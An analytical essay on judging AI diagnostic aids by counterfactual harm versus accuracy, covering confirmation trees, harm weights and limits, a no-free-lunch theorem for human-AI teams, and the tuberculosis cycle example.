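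Whether the tree counts as turning a correct judgment into a wrong one can also depend on which doctor goes first. The tree's answer is always the majority view of the two doctors and the AI. Suppose Dr Adams would recognise a melanoma that Dr Brown and the AI would both miss. If Adams goes first, the AI disagrees and Brown breaks the tie against her, so her correct judgment is replaced by a wrong one. If Brown goes first, he and the AI agree, and nobody asks Adams. The patient gets the same wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't count as harm because the first doctor was already wrong.

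Average accuracy is also easier to measure. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, study decisions in which a loss may count for more than a gain. If *g* and *h* are again the shares of cases that an aid corrects and spoils, and *u*_g and *u*_l are the values placed on a gain and a loss, the aid's value (ignoring other costs) is

*u*_g *g* − *u*_l *h* = *u*_g (*g* − *h*) − (*u*_l − *u*_g) *h*

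A randomised trial can estimate *g* − *h* but can only bound *h*. If gains and losses count equally, the last term disappears, so the trial's estimate of *g* − *h* is enough.

### How much more a loss would have to count

Those who give losses extra weight reply that making someone worse off is a different act from failing to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues appeal to the medical principle of doing no harm, under which causing the death of a patient who would have survived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. On this view, the 69 patients whose correct diagnoses the tree overruled have a complaint against the clinic that patients whose wrong diagnoses went uncorrected do not, because they would have been diagnosed correctly if the clinic had let their doctor's judgment stand.

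How much more a loss counts decides which arrangement is best. The tree corrects about 7.8% more of all cases than advice does and spoils about 4.3% more. The two are equally good if one loss counts as much as 7.8/4.3, or about 1.8, gains. The same calculation for every pair in the table gives this ranking:

| One loss counts as much as | Best arrangement |
|---|---|
| less than 1 gain | AI alone |
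| 1 to 1.8 gains | confirmation tree |
| 1.8 to 2.7 gains | person with advice |
| more than 2.7 gains | person alone |

The 1.8 is probably too low, because the tree's losses can't be as high as 6.9% of cases. Suppose the AI is wrong about a case that a share *p* of people would judge correctly. The tree turns a correct answer into a wrong one when the first person is right and the second is wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or at most 25%. The AIs were wrong in 23% of cases, so the tree's losses are at most about 5.8% of all cases. The 47% may be misleading here because it seems to weight every case equally, however many people disagreed with the AI about it.

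The paper reports another comparison that avoids this problem. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the tree's extra gains are 8.0% of all cases and its extra losses 2.7%, so the ranking would reverse if a loss counted as much as 2.9 gains. Advice would become worse than no aid if a loss counted as much as about 3.5 gains. The two calculations give gains of 3.5 and 5.3 points, while the measured gain was 4.45, so the ranking probably reverses when a loss counts as much as 2 to 3 gains.

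A weight of 3 isn't extreme for someone who takes "do no harm" seriously. But a much higher weight would rule out ordinary advice as well as the tree. Anyone who rejects the tree for its losses and still wants doctors to have AI advice needs a weight in a fairly narrow range. (Whether any such weight is compatible with expected-utility theory is itself disputed.)

Setting a limit on harm avoids having to choose a weight for it. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) accept that a policy for a whole population will probably harm someone, and look for the largest benefit that keeps harm below a limit. In one example they discuss, a treatment cuts deaths by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms none of the women, but it saves 49% of the men and kills 21%. Average benefit gives no reason to treat either group first, but Scauda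 and colleagues would start with the women. In general, they rank groups by the benefit of a change divided by the most harm it could do, then make changes from the top of the ranking down until they reach the limit.

A clinic could use the tree in the same way. If doctors are right with probability *p*, the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are unrelated, then

gains / losses = (1 − *p*)*qp* / [*p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)] = *q* / (1 − *q*)

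The ratio depends only on the AI's accuracy. If the AI judges 90% of moles correctly, the tree would correct nine mistakes for every correct judgment it made wrong, but if the AI judges only 60% of rashes correctly, the tree would correct just 1.5. With a tight limit on harm, the clinic could use the tree for moles and leave rashes to the doctors.

### The cost and choice of tiebreakers

The simulated tree needed a tiebreaker in 34% of cases on average, ranging from 20% to 49% depending on the dataset. Per 1,000 cases, that is about 340 extra human judgments for 44.5 more right answers than advice produces, or nearly eight judgments for each additional right answer. Some of the tree's advantage may come from this extra work. The researchers didn't test advice combined with a second opinion, which would be the fairer comparison. Berger and colleagues found that in six datasets the tree used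 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a vote of three humans and was up to ten points more accurate.

The choice of tiebreaker matters a great deal. In five datasets, the same people answered with and without advice, so they can be sorted into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The tree beat advice by 8.0 points for the weakest third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the strongest third. The next table shows the difference in points for each pairing.

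| First judge | Weak tiebreaker | Middling tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middling | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

The researchers suggest saving senior doctors for the disputed cases. A hospital would probably gain less than the last column implies, because the researchers ranked people on the same answers they used in the tree. Some of the "strong" tiebreakers were partly lucky on those cases, and a hospital would have to choose its own from past performance. Luck may also explain the opposite pattern in one skin-cancer dataset, which had about 14 lesions per dermatologist and showed a gain of 8.4 points for strong performers and none for weak ones.

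Breast screening in Britain resembles the tree. Two people read each mammogram, and arbitrators settle disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI from Google on past mammograms from 45,602 women, and had pairs of human readers arbitrate. Unlike the tree's tiebreakers, these arbitrators saw the AI's opinion. Accuracy was about the same as with two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 53%, but total reading time fell by an estimated 40% because the AI did half the initial readings.

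The arbitrators dismissed 93 women whom the AI had correctly flagged. Most of these women were diagnosed only later, between screenings or at the next one, but for at least 36 of the 93, the AI had marked the wrong place. Arbitration also overturned correct judgments when no AI was involved. Of the 352 cancers that the original screening had found, the final decision missed 7.4% with two human readers and 7.7% with the AI. A hospital that held an AI to a 5% limit would be setting a stricter standard than its own arbitrators meet.

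### No free lunch

The tree beat advice in ten datasets out of ten, but this doesn't guarantee that it will do well in an eleventh. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that such guarantees are impossible under these conditions:

- The question has two possible answers, and the aim is to be right as often as possible.
- Each member of the team gives a calibrated probability, so that of all the patients to whom a member gives an 80% chance of illness, 80% are ill.
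- A fixed rule, with no randomness, turns the members' probabilities into one answer.
- The rule uses nothing but those probabilities, and the guarantee must hold however the members' errors are related.

Under these conditions, a rule that is never less accurate than its *least* accurate member must always follow the same member. The only real exception is when another member gives a probability of 0% or 100%.

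An example with two clinics shows why. In both, a doctor and an AI each give every patient either an 80% or a 40% chance of being ill.

| Doctor | AI | Patients | Ill in clinic A | Ill in clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The doctor and the AI are calibrated in both clinics, and each is correct for 70 of the 100 patients. Suppose a rule averages their probabilities. When they disagree, the average is 60%, so the rule's output is "ill". The rule is correct for 80 patients in clinic B, more than either the doctor or the AI, but for only 60 in clinic A, fewer than either. Its output can't depend on the clinic, because its inputs are the same probabilities in both. Choosing "healthy" whenever they disagree would reverse the two results.

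The proof constructs a clinic like A for any rule that doesn't always follow the same member. For each member, it finds a set of probabilities at which the rule contradicts that member, and builds a group of patients for whom the rule is then wrong. Mixing these groups makes the rule less accurate than every member of the team.

The tree is a majority vote, which is one of the rules that can fail. Suppose two doctors and an AI are each right in 80 of 100 cases. If all three are right in the same 70 cases and each is the only one right in ten others, the tree is right in just 70. Errors did not overlap this badly in the ten datasets.

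Peng and colleagues describe two ways to get a guarantee. The first is for the members' errors to be independent, which nobody can ensure for a human and an AI. The second is for the rule to learn from past cases how the members' combined answers relate to the truth. For example, records from clinic A would soon show that patients are healthy when the doctor and the AI disagree. The theorem doesn't rule out coverage preservation, because CUP learns in this second way and because Peng and colleagues leave open what holds for prediction sets and for questions with more than two answers.

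*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that assign each case to either the human or the AI. Such a system has to know which cases each handles better, but it can't fully learn this if the human relies on information the system doesn't have.

A guarantee that an AI will never turn a correct answer into a wrong one is stricter than a guarantee about average accuracy. On a question with two answers, the AI could meet it only if it overruled the human only when it was certain she was wrong. Even a calibrated 95% confidence isn't enough. If the AI gives 1,000 patients a 95% chance of being ill, 50 of them are healthy. If the doctor calls 50 of them healthy, they may be the same 50, and the AI would then be wrong every time it overruled her.

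## A tuberculosis example against minimising counterfactual harm

The choice between the confirmation tree and ordinary advice depended on how much more a lost correct answer counts than a corrected mistake. Some statisticians think it should count no more, and that tracking losses separately leads to bad decisions. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue for tracking losses separately, using the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

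The table shows what happens to 100 patients if each treatment works equally often on those who would have lived without it and those who would have died.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
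| Survivors | 80 | 80 |

Both treatments leave 80 survivors, but treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. A trial that recorded only survival could not justify this preference, because survival would be 80% with either treatment and 50% without. Doctors would need to know something else, for example that some patients died of liver failure, which the disease never causes.

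To define the harm of an action, Richens and colleagues compare it with a chosen default action, which in this example is no treatment. If *U* is how well off the person ends up, then

harm = the average of max{0, *U*(default) − *U*(action)}

and the benefit is the same expression with the two terms swapped. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. It is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1), so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract λ times the harm from the utility. The agent then accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit.

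### What a utility maximiser can miss

Penalising variance does not have the same effect as penalising harm, as another of their examples shows. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and give her back the $80, or make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers her expected return.

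Richens and colleagues also applied their measure to a published model of the drug aripiprazole. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but average improvement by only 2%. These figures were calculated from a fitted model, so they do not show that real patients would benefit from the lower dose.

Their most general claim is that an agent that maximises expected utility will choose strictly harmful actions after certain changes in its environment. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and causes less harm. The proof assumes that neither the default action nor the other action is better whatever the outcome, and that no hidden factor influences both the agent's choice and the outcome.

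This result depends on the two treatments having exactly equal expected utility. A utility maximiser never chooses an action when an alternative has higher expected utility, so it can choose a strictly harmful action only when there is a tie. An agent that broke ties in favour of the less harmful action would avoid the problem, but it would need a causal model to identify that action.

Richens and colleagues prove a similar result for every objective that depends only on what actually happens, including rewards learned from human feedback. An agent with such an objective can do worse than break a tie badly. For example, if untreated patients' outcomes became much more variable, an agent that penalised variance could choose a dose that did less good and more harm. The theorem shows that such changes exist for every objective of this kind, but not that they are likely.

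### Three treatments for tuberculosis

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows how minimising counterfactual harm can go wrong when there are three options and outcomes differ by degrees. In its hypothetical example, patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. A clinic can leave them untreated, give them strong antibiotics that cause nausea, or give them weak antibiotics without side effects. Some patients stop taking the strong drugs early, and the weak drugs often fail to clear the infection, so either treatment can leave a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis.

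The table gives the results for 600 patients under each option.

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 3. Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 300 | 0 |
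| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the clinic switches to a new treatment whenever at least as many patients would do better with it as would do worse. It can't know what would have happened to each patient under the other options, but the totals limit the possibilities.

- **Strong antibiotics instead of nothing.** A patient does worse only if she would have kept latent tuberculosis and instead develops the resistant kind. Strong antibiotics leave 300 patients with resistant tuberculosis. Between none and 100 of them would have died untreated, so 200 to 300 patients do worse and 300 to 400 do better. The clinic switches.
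- **Weak antibiotics instead of strong.** A patient does worse only if the strong drugs would have cured her and the weak ones do not. The strong drugs would have cured 300 patients, and the weak ones cure between none and 100 of these. Again 200 to 300 patients do worse and 300 to 400 do better, so the clinic switches.
- **Weak antibiotics instead of nothing.** The weak drugs leave 500 patients with resistant tuberculosis, which is worse than latent tuberculosis but better than death. At most 100 of the 500 would have died untreated, so 400 to 500 patients do worse and only 100 to 200 do better. The clinic should go back to no treatment.

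By following its rule through two trials, the clinic adopts a treatment that leaves at least two thirds of its patients worse off than if it had done nothing. Under the same rule, the clinic then returns to where it started, and the cycle can repeat.

Sawant and Stensrud adapted the numbers from a puzzle about three dice. The first has the faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4; the second has 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5; and the third has 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6. Each averages 3.5, but more often than not the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third.

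### How many patients lose, and how much

Sawant and Stensrud trace the cycle to counting patients without considering how much each one gains or loses. Under the clinic's rule, saving one patient from death counts no more than sparing another some nausea. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only if its expected utility is lower than that of the existing standard of care. If each outcome's utility is its number in the table, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so no switch does harm. This definition can't produce cycles because each treatment has a single expected utility. An ordinary trial can estimate that utility.

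The ranking then depends on the utilities. With values of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 for the six outcomes, strong antibiotics come first (6.0), then weak antibiotics (5.0) and no treatment (4.2). With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment comes first (6.7), then weak antibiotics (5.8) and strong antibiotics (5.0). Sawant and Stensrud point out that suitable utilities can produce any ranking of the three. That seems acceptable, since someone has to decide how bad resistant tuberculosis is. The more serious problem with their definition is that it counts the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example as equally harmless, even though one of them kills ten patients who would have lived.

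The tuberculosis cycle does not arise under Richens and colleagues' rule, which takes into account how much each person loses. An agent using their penalty leaves its default only if the new option's expected utility is higher by at least λ times the harm. Expected utility cannot rise at every step and end where it began, so a series of such switches can't return to the start. In the tuberculosis example, the expected utilities are equal and every switch would harm someone, so the clinic would keep whichever treatment it already used. The example is a good argument against comparing numbers of winners and losers, but not against giving losses extra weight.

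### Choosing among all three options at once

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply to the tuberculosis example in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They argue that the cycle arises because the clinic compares the three treatments two at a time, so it judges each treatment against a different alternative from one comparison to the next. If the clinic considers all three treatments together, it can give each a single score that accounts for what would have happened under both of the others, and ranking the treatments by these scores can't produce a cycle.

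One such score is the average number of other options that an option outperforms. If patients' outcomes under the three options are unrelated, giving no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89, so by this score the clinic should treat nobody.

But if weak antibiotics did not exist, strong antibiotics would do better than no treatment for 58% of patients, and the clinic should prescribe them. So the clinic would be withholding strong antibiotics because weak ones exist, even though it would never prescribe the weak ones. A doctor would have trouble explaining this to a patient. Koch and colleagues use their own example to show that a preference between two options can depend on a third.

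Koch and colleagues also prove that preferences that depend on both what happens and what would have happened can satisfy the standard axioms of expected-utility theory. This answers the objection that giving extra weight to losses is incoherent. The proof does not settle whether anyone should give losses extra weight, which they say is for the decision-maker to choose.

### Fewer recoveries and unobservable patients

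In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". In one of their examples, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. The treatment may harm nobody, or it may prevent recovery in all of the 21% who would have recovered without it. Either way, fewer patients will recover if a doctor withholds the treatment for fear of harm than if everyone is treated, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to regard withholding it as ethical.

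This argument assumes that only the number of recoveries matters, which defenders of "do no harm" deny. Dawid and Senn's other objections do not depend on that assumption. They doubt that there is a definite answer to what would have happened to a patient under another treatment, unless the future is completely determined. They also argue that even the best estimates of benefit and harm would be of unclear use to a doctor. Sarvet and Stensrud, whom Koch and colleagues quote, similarly object that nobody has direct evidence that groups such as "patients the treatment would harm" exist.

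These doubts apply to the compulsory lists of Straitouri and colleagues, because their measure of harm concerns an answer that a person never gave. The doubts are weaker against the limit that Noorani and colleagues place on lost labels, because the doctor's list and the AI's are both on record.

### Answers that are only right or wrong

For aids whose answers are either right or wrong, comparing benefit with harm can't produce a cycle. If *g* is again the share of cases that an aid corrects and *h* the share that it spoils, benefit minus harm is *g* − *h*, which equals the difference in accuracy. Ranking aids by benefit minus harm is therefore the same as ranking them by accuracy. If aid B is more accurate than A, and C is more accurate than B, then C is more accurate than A. Sawant and Stensrud agree that their problem does not arise when there are only two outcomes.

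The problem can arise again when answers are graded rather than marked only right or wrong. A clinic might distinguish a correct diagnosis from a harmless mistake and a dangerous one, or score a ranked list of diagnoses. Hayden and colleagues, for example, counted how many medical students ranked diagnoses better after using a chatbot and how many ranked them worse. Comparing three chatbots in pairs this way could put each one ahead of one of the others and behind the other. Comparing average scores would not produce such a cycle.

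### When a loss counts for more

Suppose a spoiled answer counts as much as *w* corrected ones. The aid's net value is then

*g* − *wh* = (*g* − *h*) − (*w* − 1)*h*

or the difference in accuracy minus (*w* − 1) times the harm. If *w* is greater than 1, the value depends on *h*, which a trial can only bound because nobody observes both answers.

The aid that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% could have turned between 0 and 150 correct answers in 1,000 into wrong ones. With *w* = 2, its net value is therefore between +50 and −100.

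Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case loss relative to some other policy, so the result depends on which policy is used for comparison. A clinic that wants to be sure of doing no worse than its unaided doctors should adopt this aid only if *w* is at most about 1.33, because above that the net value could be negative. A clinic that instead compares itself with someone who knew the true *h* and always chose correctly would adopt the aid for any *w* up to about 1.67, because only above that is the largest possible loss from adopting it greater than from rejecting it. At *w* = 1.5, the two clinics would make opposite decisions with the same evidence and values. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to an invasive heart test, the rules for when to use the test also varied substantially with the weights and the comparison.

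Giving extra weight to losses can look absurd even when the harm is known. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil in which someone playing Russian roulette can switch from a revolver with six chambers to one with seven. If the outcomes with the two revolvers are independent, the switch saves the player's life in 14.3% of cases and kills him when he would have lived in 11.9%. If a loss counts twice as much as a gain, he should keep the six-chamber revolver, even though it is more likely to kill him.

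Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers could justify a different decision in court. Suppose cash bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants but causes the rearrest of another 12%. A judge might reasonably refuse to impose it, because she gives more weight to the harm the state does by coercion. A patient who wants a correct diagnosis is more like the roulette player. If the doctor is right five times in six and the AI six times in seven, the patient gains nothing by choosing the doctor. A clinic may still see itself as being in the judge's position, because it is responsible for the diagnoses its own system overrules.

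Even in right-or-wrong cases, extra weight on losses favours whatever is already in use. Suppose aid A is right in 80% of cases and aid B in 82%, including 5% where only A is right and 7% where only B is. If losses count double (*w* = 2), moving from A to B scores 7 − 10 = −3 points, and moving from B to A scores 5 − 14 = −9. Under this weighting, a clinic should keep whichever aid it starts with.

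### Tolerated losses add up

A limit on harm has a different weakness, which remains even when every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a hospital regularly updates its model and accepts a new version if people using it get wrong no more than 5% of the cases they got right with the previous one. Out of 1,000 cases, people working alone get 800 right. With each version, they then get wrong 40 cases that they got right before it, and get right 40 that they got wrong.

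| | Right in total | Right at the start and still right |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 800 | 800 |
| With version 1 | 800 | 760 |
| With version 2 | 800 | 720 |

Each version meets the limit and accuracy never falls, but with version 2 people get 80 of their original 800 correct answers wrong, or 10%. In general, a case that was right at the start and is wrong with version 2 must have gone wrong at one of the two steps, so

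loss from start to version 2 ≤ loss from start to version 1 + loss from version 1 to version 2

The table shows the worst case, in which version 2 loses only cases that were right at the start and recovers none of those that version 1 lost. If losses and corrections fell at random, version 2 would lose 38 more of the original 800 and recover eight, leaving 70 lost, or about 9%. The loss can also exceed 10%. If version 1 raised the number of right answers to 900, version 2 could lose 45 more of the original 800, for a total loss of 85, or 10.6%.

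The losses could keep growing with further versions. If accuracy stayed at 80%, they could reach 200 of the original 800 correct answers after five versions, but no more, because only 200 answers are wrong at any time. If the versions corrected nothing, accuracy would fall by 5% of its current value each time, and people would have lost more than half of their original correct answers after 14 versions.

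The hospital can prevent this by comparing every version with the same starting answers, as well as with its predecessor. If the lists are compulsory, it can run each new classifier on the old records that include doctors' unaided diagnoses. The 5% limit then applies to the total loss, however many versions the hospital has used.

### Judgments that already reflect earlier AI

A fixed starting point requires judgments that people made before they used AI, and those records go out of date as patients and diseases change. New judgments may already reflect what people learned from earlier aids. Suppose a doctor's first aid removed embolism from her lists so often that she stopped proposing it. If the clinic judges the next aid by her current lists, it won't count a missing embolism as a loss. Conversely, if the first aid taught her to recognise a rare disease, a second aid that removes it from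 her list counts as harmful by this measure, although she would never have named the disease without AI.

Suppose the doctor was right in 800 of 1,000 cases before she used any AI. She is now right in 750 when she works alone and in 850 with her current aid. She would be right in 820 with a cheaper aid that the clinic is considering.

| Baseline | Right | Change with the cheaper aid |
|---|---|---|
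| The doctor before AI | 800 | +20 |
| The doctor today, working alone | 750 | +70 |
| The doctor today, with her current aid | 850 | −30 |

Sawant and Stensrud's definition uses the existing standard of care as the baseline, which makes the cheaper aid harmful. Against either of the other baselines, it is an improvement. The current aid is the most accurate option whichever baseline is used, so changing the baseline affects only what the clinic calls harm. But if losses carry extra weight, the choice of baseline can change which aid ranks best, because each baseline is correct on a different set of cases and so different errors count as losses.

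Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, but they suggest that it often depends on what one person owes another. Batman harms nobody by keeping golf clubs that he might have given away, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that a customer has paid for harms the customer. A clinic would have to decide whether it owes patients the diagnosis their doctor would make alone today, the one she would have made if she had kept her skill, or the one her current aid helps her make. For doctors who have used AI since medical school, no record can show how they would have judged without it. The clinic can still test how well they do alone, but it will have to decide how good an unaided doctor ought to be.
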